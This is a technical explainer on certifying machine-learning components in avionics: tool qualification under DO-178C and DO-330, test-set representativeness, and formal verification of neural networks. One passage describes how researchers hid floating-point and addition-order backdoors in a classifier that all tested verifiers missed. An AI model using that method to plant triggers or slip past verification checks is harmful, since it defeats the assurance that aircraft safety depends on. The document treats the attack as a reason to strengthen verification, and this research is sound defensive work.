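The contractors also suggest conformal prediction, which attaches a range to each output. For the distance estimator, engineers could measure its errors on 1,999 new images, sort them from smallest to largest and take the 1,900th. If that error is 0.09 miles, the system reports each estimate as plus or minus 0.09 miles, and the range will contain the true distance at least 95% of the time on average. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but the new images must resemble those in service. Because the 95% is an average across all conditions, the range could still be wrong nearly every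 time in snow.

### When the tests do not resemble operation

Critics can raise two serious objections to applying these calculations: real test images are not independent, and they are not drawn from operational conditions.

Suppose the 18,445 images come from only 25 approaches, and the network gets either every image in an approach right or every image wrong. Testers then have only 25 independent results, and the margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows from 1 percentage point to 27. They can account for this by treating each approach as one sample and scoring it by its share of wrong images. But they would then need 18,445 approaches to get the original margin, or more than 3,000 flight hours at six approaches an hour. Even those approaches would not be fully independent if many took place at the same airport in the same weather.

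A mismatch between test conditions and operating conditions can be just as misleading. Suppose the network is wrong on 0.5% of images of clear runways and 5% of images of snow-covered ones. If 1% of the test images show snow and the rest show clear runways, the measured error rate will be about 0.55%. At a northern airport where 40% of winter approaches are to snow-covered runways, the winter error rate will be 2.3%. A larger test set with the same mix of conditions would make the 0.55% estimate more precise but would not correct for the mismatch.

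Testers can correct for a known difference like this by measuring each condition separately and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs in service. They can also make conservative assumptions. For the distance estimator, engineers could assume the 5% error rate for snow on every approach. This is safer than relying on an average, but the system may fail to meet its requirements. The MLEAP report points out that the European counterpart of section 25.1309 already requires safety assessments to account for uncertainty in a way that does not compromise safety.

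Another reply is to use monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs during flight. Cima and colleagues consider this check essential for guaranteeing performance on new inputs. If a monitor rejects images of fog, the tests need to cover only the images it accepts. But engineers have to test the monitor as well, and its mistakes may be hard to find. It could accept the picture of a 30-metre runway that misleads the distance estimator if that picture resembles familiar ones.

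Weighting and conservative assumptions don't help with runway width either if nobody has thought of it. Engineers might discover the problem by testing at more airports. Otherwise they may have to find it in the data that EASA expects the system to record once aircraft are flying with the network.

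## What it means to qualify a tool

Engineers use software tools to produce much of the evidence for an avionics program. They may use one tool to run the tests, another to measure structural coverage and another to write some of the code. A fault in a tool could introduce a mistake into the aircraft's software or hide one that is already there. To qualify a tool is to show that it can be trusted. DO-178C specifies when developers must do this, and DO-330, which RTCA issued with it in 2011, explains the process.

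### When a tool needs qualification

Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The purpose of qualification, as quoted by Holloway and Graydon, is to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. The tool is therefore compared with the work people would otherwise do, which is also imperfect.

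Suppose a script fills in the trace table for the altitude alert. If an engineer checks every link against the requirements and code, the script needs no qualification, because the engineer is responsible for finding wrong links. If the team relies on the script to report that no links are missing, the team has to qualify it. The same rule applies to a ten-line script, to the software that trains a neural network and to a language model that reviews code.

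### Why developers rarely qualify compilers

A compiler generally doesn't need to be qualified, even though it produces the instructions that run on the aircraft, because developers verify its output when they test the compiled program against its requirements. If a compiler bug dropped "or C" from line 3 of the altitude alert, test case 2, in which the aircraft is too low, would fail just as it would if the programmer had made the mistake.

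Applicants have used GCC, a free general-purpose compiler, on DAL A projects in this way. Their evidence applies only to the compiled program they tested, not to other programs or to the same program compiled with different settings. If the compiler adds library routines to the program, those routines are airborne software and need evidence of their own.

The approach works only if the tests reveal compiler errors. Tests at 10,000 feet would miss a bug that affects only altitudes above 32,767 feet. Qualifying the compiler would address such bugs more directly, but developers would have to gather evidence about its design and code, and compilers are large programs. Since developers have to test the compiled software anyway, they have little reason to do that work.

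### The three criteria and five levels

If a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the DAL of the airborne software. DO-178C gives three criteria for judging the effect of a tool error. The table combines these criteria with the levels in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular that accepts DO-330 as a method of tool qualification.

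| Criterion | What an error in the tool could do | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, where developers also use the tool's result to justify dropping or reducing a different activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error, where developers use the result only in place of the check that the tool performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

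TQL-1 is the most demanding level. DAL E software needs no qualified tools.

The earlier DO-178B had only two categories, development tools and verification tools. Pothon's guide *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) explains why revision C divided verification tools into criteria 2 and 3. DO-178C relies on several checks, or filters, so that one may catch an error that another missed. Developers who use a tool's result to drop a different check remove a filter, so the tool has to be more trustworthy to compensate. The slide set *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* attributes the problem to claims that go beyond a check's direct purpose.

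The criteria for assigning the five tool qualification levels are in DO-178C rather than DO-330 because the committee wanted other industries to be able to use DO-330. An industry that adopts DO-330 has to write its own criteria.

### What the applicant produces

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user, meaning the team that builds the avionics, and the tool's developer, often an outside vendor.

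The user first names the tool in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and states its purpose, its TQL and the activities it will replace. The user then writes tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do for this project. A requirement for a coverage analyser might be: "For every decision with up to 12 conditions, list each condition that the tests have not shown to affect the outcome on its own." The requirements can leave out functions that the project doesn't rely on.

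Next, the user installs the tool in its operational environment, the computers and software on which the project will run it, and tests it against these requirements. The user also has to validate the requirements, because no system process does this for a tool. Suppose the requirements for the coverage analyser mention "and" and "or", but the programmers also use "and then", an Ada operator that skips its second condition when the first is false. The analyser could pass every test and still overlook decisions that use "and then". Validation should reveal that the requirements omit this operator.

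At every TQL, someone must also review the tool's known problems and decide whether any undermine the operational requirements. A bug that affects only decisions with more than 20 conditions would not matter to a project that allows at most 12. Pothon concedes that this analysis may be difficult if the vendor provides no data.

A user can otherwise reach TQL-5 without evidence from the vendor about how it built the tool. This level also doesn't require a separate tool qualification plan, according to FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a paper from the RTCA and EUROCAE user group for aeronautical software. Without a separate plan, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification must describe the tool's functions and interfaces, the planned evidence, who is responsible for it, and any special considerations. These include how the team will ensure that the tool is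 deterministic, which broadly means that the same input always gives the same output.

The higher levels require evidence about the tool's own development. Holloway and Graydon set out what each level adds:

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| TQL-5 | Operational requirements, tests in the operational environment, analysis of known problems, basic configuration management and quality assurance |
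| TQL-4 | Tool requirements covering all the tool's functions and its responses to errors, with tests for each requirement |
| TQL-3 | Reviewed low-level requirements, architecture and source code for the tool; traceability between them; statement coverage |
| TQL-2 | Decision coverage of the tool's code; independence for 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | MC/DC of the tool's code; independence for 11 more objectives |

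At TQL-4, the developer must describe every function of the tool, including any the user never asked for, and analyse whether those extra functions could interfere with the ones the user needs. The developer must also specify how the tool responds to failures, to prevent wrong output. For example, a coverage analyser that runs out of memory should stop with an error message rather than present a partial report as complete.

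The sequence of TQLs resembles the one from DAL D to DAL A, but DO-330 includes no safety assessment of the tool. Tool developers check derived requirements against the operational requirements rather than referring them to the aircraft's safety assessors. The possible harm to the aircraft affects the work mainly through the TQL, so an applicant who picks the wrong criterion may carry out every later step correctly and still have too little evidence. Holloway and Graydon identify this as a way to lose confidence in the whole argument. The certification plans protect against this error because the authority can review them.

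Vendors of commercial tools cannot know what each project will need, so DO-330 lets a vendor develop a tool against general operational requirements, to which each user adds the details and limits of a particular project. Tool developers may also need to qualify the tools they use. A tool that could insert an error into the one under development needs the same tool qualification level (TQL) as that tool, while TQL-5 is enough for one that could only fail to detect an error.

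### A code generator at DAL A

Suppose the designer of the altitude alert draws LLR-58 as a diagram, and a code generator turns the diagram into line 3. If nobody will review the generated code, the generator meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. Pothon calls code generators, and similar tools that generate configuration files, the main and perhaps the only examples of criterion 1 tools. He says qualifying one takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software itself.

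The generator's requirements have to define every translation rule, such as how an "or" symbol in a diagram becomes code. Reviewers check that the rules are right, and testers check that the generator follows them. The team can then claim credit for the objectives that normally require people to review source code, including whether the code complies with the low-level requirements and traces to them. The team must still analyse how long the generated code takes to run and how much memory it uses, confirm that the generator processed every diagram, and check that the diagrams are correct.

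The team may also be able to reduce testing. One option in DO-330's supporting material is to verify the code from a representative set of diagrams once, during qualification, instead of repeating the low-level tests for every new version of the aircraft's software. The team must show that this is equivalent to the tests it replaces, which depends on how well the sample represents the real diagrams. For a program as small as the altitude alert, leaving the generator unqualified and reviewing its four lines of output would take much less work.

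### A coverage analyser at DAL A

The coverage analyser runs the team's tests and reports whether they achieve MC/DC. Its output does not go into the airborne software, and the team uses the tool only in place of measuring coverage by hand, so it meets criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5, even though the software is DAL A.

The team can test the analyser on small programs for which engineers have worked out the coverage by hand. For line 3 of the altitude alert, with only test cases 1, 3 and 4, the analyser should report that the tests have not shown that C affects the outcome. When the team adds test case 2, it should report full coverage. Other examples should include each type of operator that the programmers use and decisions with 12 conditions, which is the most that the operational requirements allow.

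If the analyser wrongly reported full coverage after three tests, the team would get no warning that test case 2 was missing. But HLR-21 also requires a test with the aircraft too low, so an engineer comparing the tests with the requirements should notice the gap. The remaining checks help explain why the lowest level is acceptable here.

### A static analyser that replaces a review at DAL A

A static analyser examines source code without running it. Suppose an analyser can prove that no calculation in a program will divide by zero or overflow (produce a number too large to store). If the team uses this proof only to replace its own search for these errors in the code, the analyser meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

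The team might also drop its review of how the design handles these errors, because the analyser has found that they cannot occur. This use falls under criterion 2 because the analyser did not perform that review. The analyser therefore needs TQL-4, even though the program, its version and its output have not changed. On a DAL C project, both uses would need only TQL-5.

At TQL-4, the team needs requirements for all the analyser's functions, probably from the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the team can try to produce the missing evidence itself, or keep the design review and qualify the analyser at TQL-5. Keeping the review also helps with DAL A and B software, for which EASA recommends considering runtime protection because static analysis alone may not be appropriate.

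Pothon describes another route, in which the team begins at TQL-5, keeps doing the review and records whether it finds anything. If it never does, the team can offer this record as part of the case for TQL-4. The record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because even if reviewers find no missed errors in 300 similar modules, the 3/*n* rule only limits the share of modules with missed errors to about 1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the reviewers would have noticed every such error.

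Tools that produce mathematical proofs had rarely gone through qualification when NASA commissioned a study of the subject in 2014. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, by engineers from Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa, describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies stated properties. NASA also sponsored a simulated qualification of CodeHawk, a static analysis engine. Both exercises give applicants worked examples, but neither was an approval on a real aircraft project.

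The Kind 2 team also explored having the tool write out each proof so that a separate program could check it. Developers could then qualify the checker instead of Kind 2, which is attractive because checking a proof is usually much simpler than finding one.

Pothon lists conditions for using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. The checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, the unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker, and the two must not share a fault, for instance through a common library. Pothon notes that DO-330 mentions comparing the results of two different unqualified tools without defining the effect, so authorities may disagree about whether this removes the need for qualification.

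### Reuse, new environments and new versions

A tool is qualified only for the project whose certification plan names it. A vendor can sell evidence that makes qualification easier, but it cannot sell a tool that is already qualified for every customer. The statement "this coverage analyser is qualified" is therefore incomplete. A complete statement would be "version 4.1 of this coverage analyser is qualified at TQL-5 to measure MC/DC of Ada code, for decisions with up to 12 conditions, on the computers that the altitude-alert team uses."

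Qualification can cover only part of a tool. The definition of a software tool in O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* includes "a functional part" of a program, so a team can qualify a tool's coverage report but not its chart-drawing feature. If any function needs a stricter level than TQL-5, the team must show that less strictly qualified functions cannot affect that function's output.

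A tool's qualification can be narrow. An emulator, for example, imitates the aircraft's computer on an ordinary one, and developers need to qualify it if they want to use its results as evidence that the program is compatible with the aircraft's computer. They can run a representative set of tests on both and compare the results, but the qualification covers only the tests for which they have shown the two to be equivalent.

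Developers do not always have to repeat the whole qualification when a tool or its use changes. EASA says they should analyse changes such as a new tool version or a modified use. The table shows what a change typically requires under DO-330 and the authorities' guidance.

| Situation | What the team does |
|---|---|
| New project with the same tool version, operational requirements and environment, and the same or a lower TQL | Confirms that nothing relevant has changed, reuses the evidence and names the tool in the new plan |
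| New workstation or operating system | Analyses the effect, checks that the developer's test environment still represents the new one, and repeats the user's tests as needed |
| New version of the tool | Analyses the changes and repeats the affected verification |
| Use that requires a higher TQL | Supplies the additional evidence for that level |
| Verification tool qualified under DO-178B that now needs TQL-4 | Requalifies the tool under DO-330 |

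The last row applies to the static analyser if the team qualified it under DO-178B and now wants to drop the design review. The FAA lets teams keep using their DO-178B qualification process for a verification tool that needs only TQL-5, but they must still analyse any changes and verify the tool again.

The work of qualifying a new version varies greatly with the TQL. For the coverage analyser, the team can rerun its small example programs, perhaps in an afternoon. A new version of the code generator may require fresh reviews of its requirements and code, new tests and another MC/DC analysis. A team therefore has good reason to keep one version of a code generator throughout a project, even after the vendor releases a better one. The team then has to keep checking newly reported bugs in the old version, because any of them could affect code it has already generated.

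## Qualifying training tools and neural-network verifiers

Machine-learning tools need qualification in the same circumstances as any other tool, but their errors can reach the aircraft in a different way. For example, a mistake in a labelling program's output can affect every weight in the network, even though the program contributes no code to the airborne software.

### The toolchain, link by link

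The table lists the main tools behind the distance estimator, with one mistake each could make and a later check that could find it.

| Tool | Possible mistake | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool | Records every distance 2.5% too long | Comparison with an independent measurement |
| Simulator or image generator | Draws wet runways without reflections | Tests on real images of wet runways |
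| Data-splitting script | Puts images from one approach in both the training and test sets | Review of the flight recorded for each image |
| Training framework | Adjusts the weights wrongly | Tests of the frozen model |
| Converter | Rounds the weights too coarsely or drops a layer | The same tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Neural-network verifier | Reports a proof of something false | None, unless someone checks the proof |

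Whether a labelling tool needs qualification depends on which images it labels. If it labels only training images, tests against independently measured distances should reveal its mistakes. If it also labels the test images, a mistake can go unnoticed, as with the uncorrected antenna offset. The tool would then need qualification to at least TQL-5 under DO-178C's criteria, unless people check its labels another way.

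*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines a chain of programs that produces synthetic images. A script describes the scenario, a modelling program builds the scene, and a renderer turns the scene into labelled images. If the label comes from the scene rather than the finished image, it may not match the image. For example, a renderer with the wrong camera focal length might draw a runway two miles away as it would look from 2.2 miles, but the label would still be two miles.

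Tests on real images would expose that mistake, but developers may have only simulated images of rare conditions. Qualifying the simulator would then be of limited help, because tests against its operational requirements can show that it draws snow as specified, but not that snow looks like that through the aircraft's camera.

### Why EASA prefers to verify the frozen model

Under EASA's objective LM-03, applicants must identify the hardware and software they use for training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants have to qualify this environment only if they claim certification credit for it, and that EASA would prefer them to focus on the frozen model.

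A training framework used without certification credit is much like an unqualified compiler, because developers verify its output. If an applicant claimed credit for the framework, it would meet DO-178C's criterion 1, because the weights it produces go into the aircraft. It would then need TQL-4 at DAL D and TQL-3 at DAL C, and TQL-3 would require a review of the framework's source code. Frameworks such as PyTorch are large, change often and depend on other libraries, so few applicants would attempt this.

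Applicants would also gain little from qualifying the training framework. A framework with no bugs could still produce the network that estimated distance as if every runway were 45 metres wide. Correct training on poor data gives a poor network, so applicants have to verify the frozen model in any case.

The comparison with compilers is imperfect because developers review source code before testing the compiled program, while tests of a network only sample its behaviour and could miss a framework bug that spoils the output in one rare condition. An accidental bug of this kind adds little that is new, though, because ordinary training can cause the same failure and applicants already need evidence against it. Deliberate tampering is different because an attacker can choose a flaw that the tests will miss.

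The scripts that divide the data and calculate the scores warrant closer scrutiny than the framework. If the scoring script skips images for which the network returns no answer, the network may appear to pass ML-12 when it has failed, and no later test will correct the score. A second engineer can recalculate the score with separate code, which is much easier than qualifying a framework.

### Two copies of one network

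Developers usually convert a trained network at least twice, once for the aircraft's computer and, if they use a neural-network verifier, once for the verifier. Most verifiers read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files.

An error in the copy of the network converted for the aircraft becomes part of the airborne software, so EASA's objective LM-06 covers that conversion. The verifier works on a separate copy, and an error there cannot harm the aircraft directly but can lead to a valid proof about the wrong network.

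*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. It notes that the format's documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. An ONNX file also doesn't specify the order in which a computer should add numbers, and that order can change the result. A working group has begun writing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

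Developers can run both copies of the network on the same images and compare the outputs. This would catch a missing layer at once, but it would not show that the copies agree on every possible image. A proof that covers every image in a region would therefore still depend partly on a comparison of samples.

### How a verifier works on a small network

A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

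Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are changes in the brightness of two pixels, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 3.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The output *y* is the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, so the network is right whenever *y* is above zero. The verifier has to prove that *y* stays above zero for every allowed change in brightness.

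The simplest method carries intervals through the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. *h*₂ has the same range. The output therefore lies between 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5 and 3.5. Because the lower bound is below zero, the verifier hasn't proved the property, but it hasn't found a counterexample either.

The interval is too wide because it allows both neurons to reach 2 at once. That cannot happen, since *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is −1. The verifier can deal with this by splitting the range of *x*₂ in half:

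| Range of *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Lowest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

Both halves stay above zero, which proves the property. The true minimum is 1.5, but the verifier doesn't need to find it.

Splitting becomes expensive as networks grow, because halving the range of each of 75 inputs once gives 2⁷⁵ cases. Verifiers therefore try to get more from each case by keeping track of how neurons depend on the inputs. DeepPoly, a method that Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, limits each neuron with straight lines. When a ReLU's input *z* lies between −2 and 2, its output never exceeds *z*/2 + 1. Adding this limit for both neurons gives:

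*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and *y* is at least 0.5 without any splitting. Many leading verifiers combine such limits with splitting.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it can prove every true property. The interval method is sound but not complete, since it failed to prove a true property. An incomplete verifier makes certification take longer, but an unsound one can lead engineers to miss a fault.

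A neural-network verifier can fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one, so it needs the same qualification levels as the static analyser. These are TQL-5, or TQL-4 at DAL A or B if developers also use the verifier's proofs to justify dropping a different activity.

### A collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) applies the Marabou verifier to a network that had already steered a light aircraft in a controlled flight test. The network takes eight measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), and outputs a turn rate of up to 3° per second in either direction. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder.

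The team asked whether the network ever lets the aircraft cross the 2,000-metre limit when a turn could have prevented it. Marabou can handle only linear conditions, but the change in distance depends on cosines. For two aircraft at the same speed *v*, the distance changes at this rate:

*v* × (cos α − cos φ)

Here α is the angle between the intruder's course and the line joining the two aircraft, and φ is the angle between that line and the aircraft's own course after its turn. The distance shrinks when α is larger than φ, which is a linear condition. For example, if an intruder on the right is converging by 2°, the aircraft has to turn left by at least 2° in the next second.

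The team considered only courses within 3° of each other, where the network's choice makes a difference. It sampled intruder positions from straight ahead to directly behind and found violations at every angle it tried. Cofer describes the unwanted behaviour as the aircraft failing to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The team also checked six kinds of encounter, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. The network did not behave as expected in five of them. The team separately checked how small input changes affected the output at five arbitrary points. At one point, changing the scaled inputs by no more than 0.02 (about 3.6° for an angle) could switch the output from a strong left turn to a right turn, so sensor noise could make the aircraft swing back and forth.

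Liu and colleagues think the simulator rarely reached these critical positions, so the network had little training in them. They suggest adding the counterexamples to the training data. Their results show how a verifier can add to flight tests, which cover only the encounters that someone arranges. However, the analysis covered single moments and did not show that a real flight would lead to each one.

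Some tools can also follow the aircraft's motion over time. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, covers five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and the logic that switches between them. Two verification tools guaranteed safety in every scenario the study proposed, even with some uncertainty about the aircraft's starting position.

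### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Engineers can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to check a proof. At VNN-COMP 2023, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of image networks, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

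For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples by training each one to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They then ran strong automated attacks and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks failed to find, which left 206 across 26 small networks. Any verifier that reports a proof in one of these cases is wrong.

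They tested four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The table converts their percentages into counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
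| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh neurons; vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The last two tools have 20 fewer cases because they do not support vision transformers, a type of image network. A tool that often gives no answer can also get a score of zero more easily. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary cases from the simplest image networks in the set, and NeuralSAT proved up to 47.5%.

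α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of the Marabou failures is still unknown, although its developers suspect the link to an outside solver.

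The shared error shows the risk for applicants who want to avoid qualification by comparing two verifiers, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have agreed on most of these false proofs. TQL-5 tests might also have missed the error, unless the operational requirements mentioned windows that move by a different amount. SoundnessBench would be useful alongside these tests, but a clean result would apply only to the kinds of network in the benchmark.

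### How large a network can be

Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small so that verifiers could handle them, but the tools still left many ordinary cases unresolved. The best result fell from 47.5% with one convolution layer to 32.5% with two. These networks may be unusually hard to verify because of how the team trained them, and some unresolved cases may contain undiscovered counterexamples.

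The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. One of the networks has about 2.1 million weights, slightly more than the distance estimator, but takes only ten inputs. The image networks in the set take 25 or 75. The runway-sign classifier takes 49,152 inputs, from a 128 by 128 pixel colour image. Difficulty also depends on how wide a range of inputs the proof has to cover and on how developers trained the network.

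Faster methods can handle much larger networks by proving less. Lipschitz certification calculates a limit, *L*, on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the right answer leads by more than *L* × ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the answer. For instance, with *L* = 3 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 1.2 is enough because the scores can shift by at most 0.9. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that recent work has applied the method to networks with billions of parameters. But the method covers only small changes around one input at a time, and it may fail to certify a safe input.

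In aviation, formal verification is therefore most promising for networks with a few numerical inputs. Cofer suggested in 2023 that formal proofs could help justify such networks even at DAL A, but excluded networks that work from images, which would rule out the distance estimator.

### Proofs about arithmetic that the aircraft does not perform

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first.

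In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like these to build backdoors. They added neurons that made a handwritten-digit classifier give wrong answers only when a sum came out a particular way. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order in which the processor added the numbers.

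They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the best-hidden of the three that depended on the order of addition, although the latter never activated in any of the eight computing environments they tried. The verifiers' calculations were sound for exact numbers, but the deployed network used different arithmetic.

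These were deliberate attacks, and honest developers face a much smaller risk. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had proved correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, he found no test images with false certificates caused by rounding at the usual sizes of disturbance. He found false certificates only for disturbances of about two millionths or less. He then altered the weights of one network so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs, at least 7.9% of certificates were false.

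Rounding is therefore unlikely to undermine a proof about a network that a team trained itself, but someone still has to check. The risk is greater if the weights come from an outside supplier, because accuracy tests and an ordinary verifier could both miss tampering.

Avionics developers have an advantage here because they can fix the precision, rounding and order of every addition. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval method is sound for the deployed network if it follows exactly the same steps as the network. A proof obtained this way applies only to that precision, rounding and order, so a new compiler setting that reorders additions could require new proofs. EASA already expects an impact analysis when applicants change the computer or software that runs a network.

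Another solution, from Murray, is for Lipschitz certification to require a larger lead that also covers the worst possible rounding error. The check still takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of his networks. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate, unverified Python program.

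### Qualifying a small checker instead of a large verifier

The Kind 2 team explored qualifying a proof checker instead of the tool that finds the proofs, and this approach also works for neural networks. The verifier outputs each proof as a certificate for the checker. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) argues that proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible because it is so large and complex.

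The two-neuron network shows what a certificate contains. To prove that *y* is always above zero, the verifier assumes the opposite, that *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at least 3.5, and looks for a contradiction:

*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1

*h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1

*x*₁ ≤ 1

3.5 ≤ *h*₁ + *h*₂

Adding the four lines gives 3.5 ≤ 3, which is impossible. In general, the verifier may have to multiply each line by some number before adding. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that each line is valid for the network and, if the verifier split the problem into cases, that the cases cover every input.

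Marabou can produce such certificates. Its first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could introduce rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover, which let them run the checker and prove it correct in the same language. Komendantskaya calls the Imandra version the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

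The checker for Marabou's proofs uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. It accepts only Marabou's proofs, which cover networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear functions. Developers who use α,β-CROWN would need another checker.

Singh and colleagues' ProveSound instead checks automatically whether a verifier's mathematical rules are sound. For example, it can confirm that *z*/2 + 1 is an upper limit for the ReLU. But it checks a separate description of the rules, not the verifier's code, so auto_LiRPA's rules could have passed despite its mistake about average pooling.

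At TQL-5, a checker saves little paperwork, because applicants can qualify even a large verifier without evidence about its code. Its main benefit there is much better protection against false proofs. At TQL-4, developers need requirements and tests for every function of the tool, so a small checker would also save work.

The checker cannot verify whether the property was the right one to prove, or whether rounding on the aircraft could change the answer. It also depends on an accurate description of the network. If the checker and the verifier both use a file from the same faulty converter, the checker will accept a proof about a network that differs from the one on the aircraft.

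## Qualifying language models, benchmarks and graders used as checkers

A checker for neural-network proofs is a small program that follows fixed rules. Developers now use language models as checkers too, although nobody can read a model's rules or test more than a sample of its behaviour. Engineers use some models to draft and trace conventional software. AI companies use others to grade AI systems, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

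### Drafting and tracing conventional software

Language models fall under the same qualification rule as any other tool. The table shows how that rule and DO-178C's three criteria for tool errors apply to the altitude alert.

| Use of the language model | Check that makes qualification unnecessary | Criterion if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts LLR-58 from HLR-21 | An engineer reviews the draft against HLR-21 | Probably 1, because an error would pass into the code |
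| Writes line 3 | Engineers review the code and test it | 1 |
| Drafts test cases 1 to 4 | An engineer compares the inputs and expected results with the requirements | 3 |
| Proposes trace links | An engineer checks every link and looks for missing ones | 3 |
| Reviews code in place of an engineer | An engineer repeats the review | 3, or 2 if the team also drops a different activity |

If a language model's code were used without review, the model would need to be qualified to TQL-1 at DAL A, TQL-3 at DAL C and TQL-4 at DAL D. TQL-1 and TQL-3 require reviewed low-level requirements for the tool itself, which nobody can supply for a language model's weights. TQL-4 requires tests for every function of the tool, and a general-purpose model has no finite list of functions. TQL-5 is the only realistic level, because it relies on testing the tool in its intended use.

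Even TQL-5 is hard to meet, since the certification plan has to explain how the team will ensure that the tool is deterministic. Developers can set a model's temperature to zero to reduce the randomness in how it picks each token. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, but warn that repeated runs may still give slightly different output.

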